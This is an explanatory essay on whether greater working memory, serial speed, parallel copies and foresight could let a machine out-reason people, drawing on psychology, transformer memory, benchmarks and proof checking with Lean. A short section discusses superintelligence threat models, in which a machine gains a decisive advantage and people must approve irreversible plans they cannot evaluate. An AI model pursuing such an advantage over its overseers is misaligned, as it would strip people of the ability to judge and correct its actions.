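# How more working memory, speed and foresight could let a machine out-reason people, and whether people could understand its solutions

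## What the question asks and the terms it needs

On 21 November 2026, the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and Mathlib is its library of established mathematics. The communities' statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), left the proof's new ideas for mathematicians to explain.

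A mathematician and an AI model had found that proof together. In such work, a machine can keep more information ready for use than a person can, carry out each step faster, and, if it has learned from enough examples, estimate which steps are likely to succeed. The question of discovery is whether these advantages let a machine reach solutions that people could not reach in feasible time, meaning a time short enough to matter to the people concerned. The question of comprehension is whether people can understand such a solution once it exists. The answers may differ, because a machine might need years of computation to find an idea that a student then grasps in an afternoon. People have also long used discoveries of their own that they did not understand. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

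### Reasoning as search

Treating reasoning as a search through candidate solutions makes both questions more precise. This view owes much to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. Their 1975 ACM Turing Award citation credits them with developing heuristic search, in which rules of thumb steer a program towards promising steps, and with theories of human problem solving written as working programs.

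A problem's search space is the set of all its candidate solutions. In a maze where every route involves ten successive choices among three corridors, the search space contains 3^10, or 59,049, routes. Exactly one leads to the exit. The branching factor is the average number of options at each step, which here is three. A walker who tries one route a minute without stopping could need 41 days to find the exit, though on average she would need about half that.

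Speed only reduces the time the search takes. A walker a thousand times as fast tries the same routes in the same order but finishes within an hour.

Anticipation changes the order in which the walker tries the routes. Suppose that a faint draught blows from the exit, and that following it leads her into the right corridor nine times out of ten. She can then give every route a prior, the probability that a reasoner assigns to a candidate before testing it, and start with the most likely. The route that follows the draught at every junction has a 35 per cent chance of being right (0.9^10). Twenty other routes depart from the draught exactly once, and 180 depart from it twice. There is a 93 per cent chance that the right route is among these 201, and at her old pace she can try them all in under three and a half hours. This is probabilistic anticipation, which means using estimated probabilities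 to predict which steps will succeed, or what will happen next, so that one need try fewer possibilities. How well it works depends on how good the guesses are. If the draught came from the dead ends, the true route would be one of the last she tried.

Working memory is the information a reasoner can hold and combine at one moment, as opposed to what it has stored and must fetch. It matters when clues must be considered together. For example, if the corridors at each junction are numbered 0, 1 and 2, a notice at the entrance might give the rule that the numbers of the correct corridors at the second, fifth and ninth junctions add up to one or four. That rule alone eliminates two thirds of the routes. Ten such rules, each fixing the remainder when a sum of this kind is divided by three, leave a single route if none of them follows from the rest, so nobody needs to walk any other.

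But finding the route requires combining the rules, and ten are too many for a person to combine at once. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he estimates that human working memory holds some four or five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as a single unit, as a chess player does with a castled king and its pawns. Someone who solves the maze on paper has to reread the rules a few at a time and keep track of the intermediate results. A reasoner that could hold all ten in mind could work out the route without leaving the entrance. A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at once, counted in tokens (word pieces). It is uncertain how close the two are.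 Bostrom warns that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, and the warning probably applies to context windows too.

### Finding, checking and understanding

Finding the way out of the maze may take 59,049 walks, but checking a route that somebody else has found takes only one. A solution is checkable if a person or a program can confirm that it is correct, whether or not anyone knows why it works. A list of ten turnings is checkable, but it doesn't show why those turnings are right. A solution is intelligible if a person can grasp the reasons for it well enough to reconstruct it and use its ideas on new cases. For example, somebody who notices that the right corridor always slopes downhill can work out the route again without the list, and perhaps get through the next maze by the same builder.

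Mathematicians mean something close to this by "understanding". Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, for whom understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. In his example, someone claims that 131 times 137 is four million. A calculator shows that the answer is 17,947, but Buzzard can reject the claim without one because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. The same reason rules out many other wrong answers.

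Roytburg also reports a case in which people could check a result without understanding it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that an AI model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture is about maps, which here are rules made of polynomials that send each point of a space to some point. Roughly, it held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, one can always work back from the map's output to the input. The counterexample is a map that has a determinant of −2 at every point but sends three different points to the same place. Anyone who knows the algebra can confirm both facts. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, agreed that one could verify the result, but said "it would be nice to be able to tell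 a story."

A long argument can be too much for people even to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, recounts that twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and were still only 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then set out to have a machine check the proof, a project that ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

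Such work uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written as code. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, released it as open-source code in 2013, and for several years after 2015 only he and one student, Sebastian Ullrich, added to it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematicians took more notice in 2021, when Lean's users confirmed a difficult argument that even Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, had been unsure about.

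Lean has two layers. A large outer layer translates what the user writes, shortcuts included, into a minimal logical language. A small core, the kernel, then checks the translation and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. The outer layer can be as big and complicated as its developers like, because the kernel will reject what an error there produces. The kernel is software too and has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and make sure that it means what mathematicians think it means.

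Until recently, the person who found a proof usually understood it, and others checked it by coming to understand it too. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof before other people understand it. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, described how researchers on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow were using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they had written it up in a form others could follow. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

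People can find, check or understand something in principle if they could do it with unlimited time and external aids, and in practice if they can do it with the time and aids they have. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second and scored them using a large store of chess knowledge from its programmers, as Steven Strogatz recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022). A person with the program's instructions and enough paper could in principle do the same work. At one position a second, without a break, that person would need more than six years to match one second of Deep Blue's work, and over eleven centuries to match three minutes spent on a single move. Similarly, someone could accept the physicist David Deutsch's argument that people can in principle understand anything that has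 an explanation, and still see little use in an explanation that takes ten lifetimes to read.

### Whether more speed and memory would mean better thought

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways an intellect could greatly exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can manage. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reports that Bostrom compares the difference in quality to the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it.

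Speed and numbers are fairly easy to compare. According to the guide, a person who worked at ten times the normal pace would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. A group also needs a task that divides into parts, and its members lose time keeping each other informed. Ten walkers do well in the maze because each can take a tenth of the routes, but ten people do no better than one at a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before.

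Quality is harder to define, and it may not be a separate thing. Bostrom's account of hardware suggests that speed and memory could produce much of it. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by working in parallel, but many useful algorithms do not divide up that way. Bostrom also thinks that a mind with more working memory might grasp intuitively what people handle only by "plodding calculation", which would look like better thought to an observer, whatever its cause.

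Discussing Bostrom's book in a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) allowed that a very large memory might make a system superintelligent if it could retrieve things efficiently and reliably, though he meant stored knowledge rather than working memory. He found it hard to connect speed itself with intelligence, since enough parallel hardware can always supply more speed. That reason fails for the step-by-step calculations Bostrom singles out, which extra hardware does not speed up. But Wilks's conclusion may still be right, because the walker in the maze is no cleverer for being a thousand times faster.

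One argument holds that quality reduces entirely to speed and memory. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any program by hand, so a person could compute whatever a quality superintelligence computes, only very slowly. But this assumes the person already has the program, and it leaves out understanding. Someone who spent eleven centuries working out Deep Blue's move might still have no idea why it was good. Design seems to matter too. Bostrom notes that seeing takes far more computation than textbook geometry but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A machine could have similar machinery for engineering or programming.

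The comparison with animals supports the same conclusion, up to a point. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a million times faster would very probably not arrive at algebra. People did, and concepts of that sort have since shrunk search spaces that defeated earlier generations. Nobody has settled whether a fast mind of the human type would keep inventing such concepts until it matched a quality superintelligence, or would reach some limit in its design. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so that they differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each can do as it stands.

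### Judging plans that people could not have produced

Catastrophe is a risk because people may have to judge a machine's plans without being able to produce comparable ones. *Superintelligence* is partly about that danger, and later writers have emphasized it more. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions could be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Smallpox and local allies contributed much to the conquest, so the example proves less than it seems to, but the claim does not depend on it.

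AI can be dangerous without being hostile. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in a few years. People would then have to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, with less time for each.

Lean can settle whether a proof is correct because the theorem states exactly what the proof has to establish. A plan to release an engineered organism or hand over control of a power grid comes with no such statement, and the direct way to test it is to carry it out. If failure would be irreversible, that test comes too late. People would have to judge the plan beforehand by the reasons for it, and they could do so only as far as they, or somebody they trusted, could understand those reasons.

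## Working memory in people and machines, and what more of it makes possible

Psychologists have measured human working memory for about seventy years, and their estimates of its capacity have fallen. The best-known estimate, a limit of about seven items, comes from George Miller (1956), who reviewed tests in which a person hears a list and immediately repeats it.

The number of items limited people's recall far more than the information in them did, which Miller had not expected. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A random decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people should manage only two or three such words. But when a researcher named Hayes had people listen to lists at one item per second, they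 could repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros, at one bit each) and still about five words. Miller called the items chunks. A beginner at Morse code hears every dot and dash as a separate chunk, while an experienced operator hears whole words as chunks.

Seven is probably too high. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people in these tests group the items and silently rehearse them, and so recall more than they hold at any one moment. To measure the capacity itself, researchers have to prevent both, for example by showing more items at once than anyone has time to rehearse, or by having people keep repeating a single word while the list is presented. Across many such tests, Cowan found an average of about four chunks. His later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives three to five for young adults.

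Cowan lists seven views that rival his own, including that memories fade with time instead of crowding each other out, and that each kind of material has its own limit. The chunks are also hard to count, because few of the studies he reviewed checked directly what their subjects were treating as a chunk. He replies that such different methods would be unlikely to all produce the number four if it meant nothing.

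Reasoning requires relating items to each other as well as holding them in mind. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. People break a problem into smaller ones whenever they can, so the researchers used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. For example, fertiliser might raise a field's yield more in wet soil than in dry, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference is larger for wheat than for barley, the interaction is three-way. The season could be a fourth variable and the slope of the field a fifth, and a person can't work out how all five interact by looking at two at a time.

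Thirty academics, all used to interpreting this kind of data, were asked to complete sentences describing graphs of interactions between made-up variables. The problems involved two to five variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the academics did no better than chance. "I kept losing information," one of them said, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study. The study tested only thirty people on one type of problem, and a five-way description also takes longer to read, which may explain some of the decline. Still, the result fits Cowan's estimate of about four items.

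The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned that a worker whose working memory is overloaded may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision. The worker may never notice what is missing.

### How chunking and paper stretch the limit

Miller's paper describes a way around the limit. The binary digits 101000100111001110 are far too many to repeat after one hearing. But if the listener splits them into threes (101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110) and converts each triple to an ordinary number, they become 504716, which most people can remember. Volunteers who studied such schemes for five or ten minutes improved less than expected, because translating one group made them lose part of the next. But the psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic and could then repeat about 40 binary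 digits.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that a man known as SF could repeat 79 random digits after more than 230 hours of practice, up from 7. Chase and Ericsson (1979) had explained his method when he could repeat 70. SF was a good long-distance runner, and as the digits arrived, one a second, he turned groups of three or four into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned groups that made no sensible time into ages or dates, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3.

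This alone would have taken him to 28 digits at most, or seven groups of four. To go beyond that, he decided in advance how to arrange the groups, and when he began to lose their order, he sorted them into subgroups. A woman who trained separately for about a hundred hours invented equally elaborate associations, mostly with dates and times of day, but didn't plan how to arrange her groups. She got stuck at about 18 digits, in four groups.

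Chase and Ericsson concluded that SF's underlying capacity had not grown. He rarely held more than four groups at any level of his scheme, and when they switched him to letters after three months of practice, his span dropped back to about six consonants. In a later paper, they described working memory as expanding with skill, in the sense that experts retrieve what they know fast enough to use it as if they were holding it in mind. Both descriptions fit SF, because he stored the digits in long-term memory and had learned to retrieve them quickly.

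SF's recall was quick only when it followed the organization he had prepared. When researchers gave him one group of digits and asked which group came before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group, and 10.0 seconds if they did not. A person looking for a relation between distant items, without knowing in advance which ones, would face that longer delay repeatedly. Chunking also depends on earlier learning. SF already knew the running times he used to group the digits, but nobody has ready-made chunks for a new kind of problem.

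Paper can store any number of items indefinitely, and it makes enormous calculations possible provided each step needs only a few items, as in long multiplication. But it does little to help a reader notice that a fact on page 3 and another on page 300 together solve a problem. Suppose a file contains 300 facts and the solution is some combination of three. There are about 4.5 million such combinations, and someone who considered one a minute without stopping would need eight and a half years. Experts do better because they have an idea of which facts belong together, but when that idea is wrong, a complete file doesn't help them much.

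### What a language model stores

Language models routinely compare distant pieces of text. Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information from the rest of the text is relevant to the token, the key is compared with other tokens' queries, and the value is the information passed on when a query and key match.

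The matching is simple arithmetic. To compare a token's query q with the key k_i of token i, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length, which gives a score s_i. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The result is the weighted average of all the values. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, the model stores and reuses them for each new token. The size of this store can easily be calculated from a model's published dimensions.

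Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 126 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each a list of 128 numbers. That makes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128, or 258,048 numbers per token, which take up about half a megabyte at two bytes each. The model's context window holds 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, so a full window takes up about 68 gigabytes. The text itself would fit into about half a megabyte. The rest of the space holds what the model has computed about each token. With a window of a million tokens, the same design would need 516 gigabytes, which is one reason developers look for ways to store less.

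The ratio of the model's 131,072 tokens to a person's four chunks, about thirty thousand to one, overstates the model's advantage in working memory. A chunk is usually a much larger unit than a token and, more importantly, the model does not combine everything it stores. Each act of matching returns one averaged list of 128 numbers, whether the context contains a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Llama performs 128 of these matches in parallel in every layer, which is a lot, but the number doesn't increase with the length of the text.

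A long text also makes it harder for any single token to stand out. Suppose one token matters and all the others get the same, lower score. To receive half the total weight, that token has to score 4.6 points higher than the rest in a text of 100 tokens, and 11.5 points higher in a text of 100,000. Training can produce such margins, but they are harder to achieve when many tokens look alike.

### How well models use long contexts

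*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how models handle similar items by giving them a stream of changing entries. For example, the entry for "visual art" is Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, then seascape, while other entries change in between. At the end, the model has to give the latest value of each entry it was told to track. A person with a pencil could easily do this by crossing out each old value. A transformer keeps the attention keys and values for Braque and Pollock, and they probably compete with the right answer, seascape.

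*Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews tests of this kind, reports that accuracy fell in every model studied as the number of interfering updates rose. The fall was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the updates lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Accuracy fell in the same way when the researchers kept the text equally long and increased only the number of entries to track, which shows that length was not the cause. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, was right almost every time with two entries and less than 5 per cent of the time with 46. Across models, size predicted accuracy, but the length of the context window did not. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 46 entries is a poor guide to where the best ones fail today. The finding about window length should hold for longer, because a longer window adds room but doesn't help a model tell old entries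 from new ones.

Researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT the n-back task, a common psychological test of whether someone can tell if each item in a sequence matches the one n places earlier, and found a limit much like the human one. But Cowan excludes this task from his estimates of human capacity because constantly updating the list is itself difficult. The similarity may therefore come from the difficulty of updating and have little to do with how much people or the model can hold.

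*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could keep track of people changing places in a line. Accuracy did not fall when the line grew from three people to five, but this is weak evidence against a narrow limit on working memory. With five people, more of the questions concerned two people who had never moved, and the starting order was enough to answer those.

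The clearest evidence that a large window differs from a large working memory comes from GraphWalks, a test that fills the context with a list of links between points in a network. In one task, the model must find the points that link directly to a given point, which it can do in a single pass through the list. In another, it must find the points a certain number of links away, so it has to use the result of one search to begin the next. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's own report on its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5, gives scores out of 100 that penalise both missed points and wrong ones. With contexts of up to a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links and 79.4 on the longer searches. It scored 91.1 on the longer searches with 256,000 tokens. The model could find nearly everything in its window but was less accurate when it had to combine what it found.

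Even so, these scores are far beyond what any person could do from memory. The ability is also improving, since Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 68.1 on the same million-token searches. *Instruction Capacity* reports that the best of 20 models followed only 68 per cent of 500 instructions given at once. That is a poor result for a contract or a safety checklist, but it amounts to 340 instructions. No human writer could keep a tenth of that number in mind while composing a page, and would instead work through the list, ticking off items.

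Models can do something similar. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, which has the same abilities as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards, stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Its window holds one million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison, so on the longest tasks it has to rely on notes or summaries, as people do. A machine with notes and a window that large can keep far more information available than a person with notes and a working memory of four chunks. These tests only begin to show how much of that information the machine can relate in a single step.

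### How memory saves time

Memory also changes how long a search takes. Suppose a driver has to visit 20 cities, one of which is home, and return home by the shortest route. The other 19 cities can be visited in 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, or about 1.2 × 10^17. A computer that tried a billion orders a second would need nearly four years to try them all. It would need almost no memory, because it only has to keep the current route and the best one so far.

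In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that uses far more memory and far less time. Suppose the driver has visited Lyon, Turin and Geneva in some order and is now in Milan. The best way to finish the trip depends on where she is and which cities remain, but not on the order of her earlier stops. The method therefore keeps only the shortest of the six possible orders for those three cities. If she had visited ten cities before Milan, it would keep only one of 3,628,800 orders.

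The method starts with short routes and builds up to longer ones. For every set of cities S and every city j in it, the computer stores C(S, j), the length of the shortest route that starts at home, visits every city in S and ends at j. To find this length, it tries each city i that could come just before j. It looks up the length of the shortest route through the other cities of S that ends at i, adds the distance from i to j, and keeps the smallest total. Once S contains every city, the computer adds the distance home from each possible last city, and the smallest total is the length of the shortest tour.

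For n cities, the usual estimate is n × 2^n stored results and n² × 2^n steps. With 20 cities, that means about 2 × 10^7 results and 4 × 10^8 steps. The computer that needed four years now needs less than half a second, and at eight bytes per result the table fills under 170 megabytes. A person working on paper at one step a second would gain in the same proportion, from almost four billion years to thirteen, ignoring the time spent searching through 20 million entries.

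The method becomes less practical as the number of cities grows. With 40 cities, the steps would take the same computer about three weeks, and the table would fill some 350 terabytes. Modern route-planning programs handle thousands of cities by other means, chiefly by proving early on that whole groups of routes can't contain the best one. Held and Karp's method is still the clearest illustration of how memory can save a machine from working out the same thing again. Memory helps in this way only where many lines of reasoning pass through the same intermediate result.

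A machine can also use less memory by taking more time, and in 2025 Ryan Williams of MIT proved that the memory saving can be much larger than previously shown. His paper, *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, concerns multitape Turing machines, a standard idealised model of a computer. He proved that if such a machine can solve a problem in t steps, a machine of the same kind can solve it using memory proportional to √(t log t). The previous general result, from the 1970s, required memory proportional to t / log t. For a computation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the requirement drops from about 25 billion cells of memory to about 6 million.

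Roughly, Williams divides the computation into blocks of time, each depending on the results of only a few earlier blocks. When he needs an earlier result, he recomputes it instead of storing it. To limit the memory this recomputation needs, he uses a technique by James Cook and Ian Mertz that temporarily uses memory already full of other data, then restores that data.

In principle, the theorem means that a reasoner with little memory can do nearly everything a reasoner with a large memory can, at least for routine computation. In practice, it would take too long. The general guarantee is only that the running time is at most exponential in the memory used, which for 6 million cells allows a number of steps nearly two million digits long. The theorem also implies an advantage for memory, because some problems that such a machine can solve with s cells of memory require close to s² steps.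 None of this is specific to people. Someone who can hold only four chunks in working memory can't hold 6 million cells any more than 25 billion, and a method for running a known program in less memory doesn't help anyone invent the program or see why it works.

### Whether some ideas are too large for a person

The idea behind Held and Karp's table can be explained in a paragraph, even though nobody could keep the whole table in mind. A stronger claim about working memory is that some abstractions are themselves too large for people to understand, because they have many parts that make sense only in relation to each other, and a person can never hold enough of them in mind at once. If so, a machine with more working memory could learn such an abstraction and reason with it as easily as people reason with numbers.

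The best evidence for the claim comes from comparing people with other animals. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that people stand apart because human brains can store more information per unit of time and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning. They reject the idea that one special adaptation, such as grammar or social reasoning, explains the gap. Their central point is that a difference in degree can produce a difference in kind.

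For example, someone who sees only AB or ABA has no reason to suspect a repeating pattern, which first appears in ABAB. A learner that can hold only three items will therefore never find the pattern, however long it studies the sequence. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to generate a given sequence. For sequences of up to about four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Rules began to appear in longer sequences.

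The animal experiments they review point the same way. In one, subjects had to learn that food was under whichever of three objects was the odd one out. Children aged three to five reached 90 per cent accuracy after about 200 trials, chimpanzees after 2,208 and monkeys after 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In another, baboons had to reproduce a sequence of taps and did reliably better than chance only with sequences of up to four, while people managed six. Children also become able to relate more things as they get older, from two at about the age of two to three at five and four, as a full analogy requires, at eleven.

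If the step from three items to four made analogy and grammar possible, a step from four to forty might make possible something that people have no name for. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. They also cite the space hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science that more memory, relative to the size of the input, always lets a machine solve additional problems, however much memory it already has.

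This argument is reasonable but has gaps. Information capacity, as Cantlon and Piantadosi define it, includes learning speed and long-term memory as well as the number of items a mind can hold. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen about as well as people could. With six numerals, they were right 65 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for people. Coming close to a human span on this task did not give them human reasoning. Species also differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute human reasoning to any one difference, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

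The evidence also doesn't show a second threshold above the human one. In the computer model, rules begin to appear at four or five items, which is about the working memory capacity of an adult. Longer sequences contain more patterns, but nothing in the model suggests another jump at forty items. The space hierarchy theorem doesn't imply one either, because it applies to all of a machine's memory, including its equivalent of scratch paper. The comparable total for a person with a notebook includes the notebook as well as the four chunks in working memory.

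The greatest difficulty for the claim is that people, and even apes, can use symbols to get around the limits of their working memory. When the objects within each of two pairs match, chimpanzees usually fail to see that the pairs have this in common. Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" can see it, presumably because the token lets them treat a relation between two things as one thing. People constantly use words this way. "Aunt" combines several family relations, and nobody who says "a hundred" has to think of ten tens. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves describe writing as an invention that made more abstract thought possible by storing information outside the head.

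Hardly anyone can follow the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" on a first reading, because it overloads working memory. But the events it describes fit within working memory when they are stated one at a time: the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed.

A machine with a larger working memory could well be the first to notice a pattern that only appears across forty items, and it might use the pattern for years before anyone broke it into parts that people can learn. Until then the pattern would lie outside what the AI researcher Donald Michie called the human window, the range of solutions that require neither too much memory nor too much calculation for a person to follow. An idea would be permanently too large for people only if no set of intermediate concepts could make it learnable, and Cantlon and Piantadosi give no example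 of such an idea.

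## Speed and copies, and why they run into exponential search

A machine can also gain an advantage over people without more working memory, by carrying out each step faster or by running many copies of itself. Writers often express the speed advantage as a ratio of hardware speeds. By Bostrom's figures, a processor completes ten million cycles in the time a neuron takes to fire once. If thought sped up in the same proportion, a machine would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

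But a neuron combines the signals that reach it through something like a thousand connections before it fires, whereas one processor cycle does little more than a single piece of arithmetic. The language model Llama 3.1 405B must multiply and add roughly 405 billion pairs of numbers to produce one token. A processor that handled one pair per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would take more than three minutes per token. Real systems are fast because they do enormous numbers of these operations at once, as brains do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* allows for a thousand transistor steps per firing and still arrives at 10,000 times human speed, but that figure describes what physics permits and is not a measurement of any machine.

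The speed of neurons is a poor guide even to the speed of a person. Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second and still transmits about 10 bits a second. They estimate that a whole person's rate is roughly the same.

### How much people and models produce per second

Zheng and Meister base a whole person's information rate on how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists rely on that predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

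People take in information slowly even when they hardly have to move, so slow fingers are not the main reason for the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the arrangement, about 65 bits of information, in 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second.

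The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5, for pressing the right button in response to a signal, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and gives tens of bits a second instead, since speech carries about 39 and reading 28 to 45. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep a person upright, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

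All these rates describe what a person takes in or puts out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. They don't measure the thinking that may come first. For example, a mathematician who works for a year and then announces which of two equally likely answers is correct has transmitted only one bit.

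The same measure works for language models, with the same caution. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives an output speed of 62 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis has published speeds of 54 and, on its Korean site, 71 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 60 tokens a second is about 2,700 words a minute, or about 22 times the typist's speed. At one bit per character, that is about 225 bits a second.

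Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a mode up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised chips at up to 750 tokens a second. That is about 34,000 words a minute, or 280 times the typist's speed. It is also close to 3,000 bits a second, which fits Zheng and Meister's expectation that machines would come to work at kilobits a second. Judging by output, the advantage in serial speed is between twentyfold and a few hundredfold, far below the ratio of ten million.

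Even this comparison makes the models look slightly faster than they are, because they write a lot before they answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model takes 214 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to write about 15,000 tokens of reasoning. It takes 19.2 minutes to complete an average task on the firm's benchmark, while the median for comparable models is 12.6 minutes. A model that wrote twice as fast but needed twice as much reasoning would take just as long.

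### One fast thinker or many copies

People think about one thing at a time. The eye sends a million signals to the brain in parallel, but a guest at a party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Zheng and Meister find this puzzling because a player who could examine many sequences of moves at once would have a powerful advantage.

The owner of a trained model can get something like that advantage by starting more copies. Each copy starts with everything the original learned in training, so it doesn't need the twenty years of education that a person does. But extra copies help only when the work can be divided among them.

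Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point about processors in 1967, and engineers now express it as a formula called Amdahl's law. If p is the share of a job that workers can divide among themselves, and n is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours. Five of those hours consist of steps that each need the result of the step before, and the other 95 can be split evenly among any number of agents. Twenty agents finish in 9.75 hours, about ten times as fast as one. Adding another 9,980 agents cuts the divisible part to 34 seconds, but the other five hours remain, so the job goes only about 20 times as fast as with one agent.

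Faster serial thinking shortens the whole job. One agent working 22 times as fast finishes in about four and a half hours, slightly sooner than the ten thousand slow agents. Ten thousand fast agents need about 14 minutes.

Real teams also lose time to communication, so they do worse than the formula predicts. But the formula applies to a job of fixed size, and John Gustafson, another computer scientist, observed in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs, in which the divisible part has grown. Research often expands in this way. A group of ten thousand can pursue hundreds of approaches at once, where one researcher would have to pick the most promising. Whoever has the right approach must still work through the argument in order.

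### Why a thousandfold speed-up adds only three steps

Search is the easiest work to divide among copies, since each copy can take its own share of the candidates. But the number of candidates usually grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, every further step multiplies the work by ten, so a machine a thousand times as fast, or a thousand copies of the original, can search only three steps further in the same time. In general, with b options at each step, a speed-up by a factor of k adds log k / log b steps.

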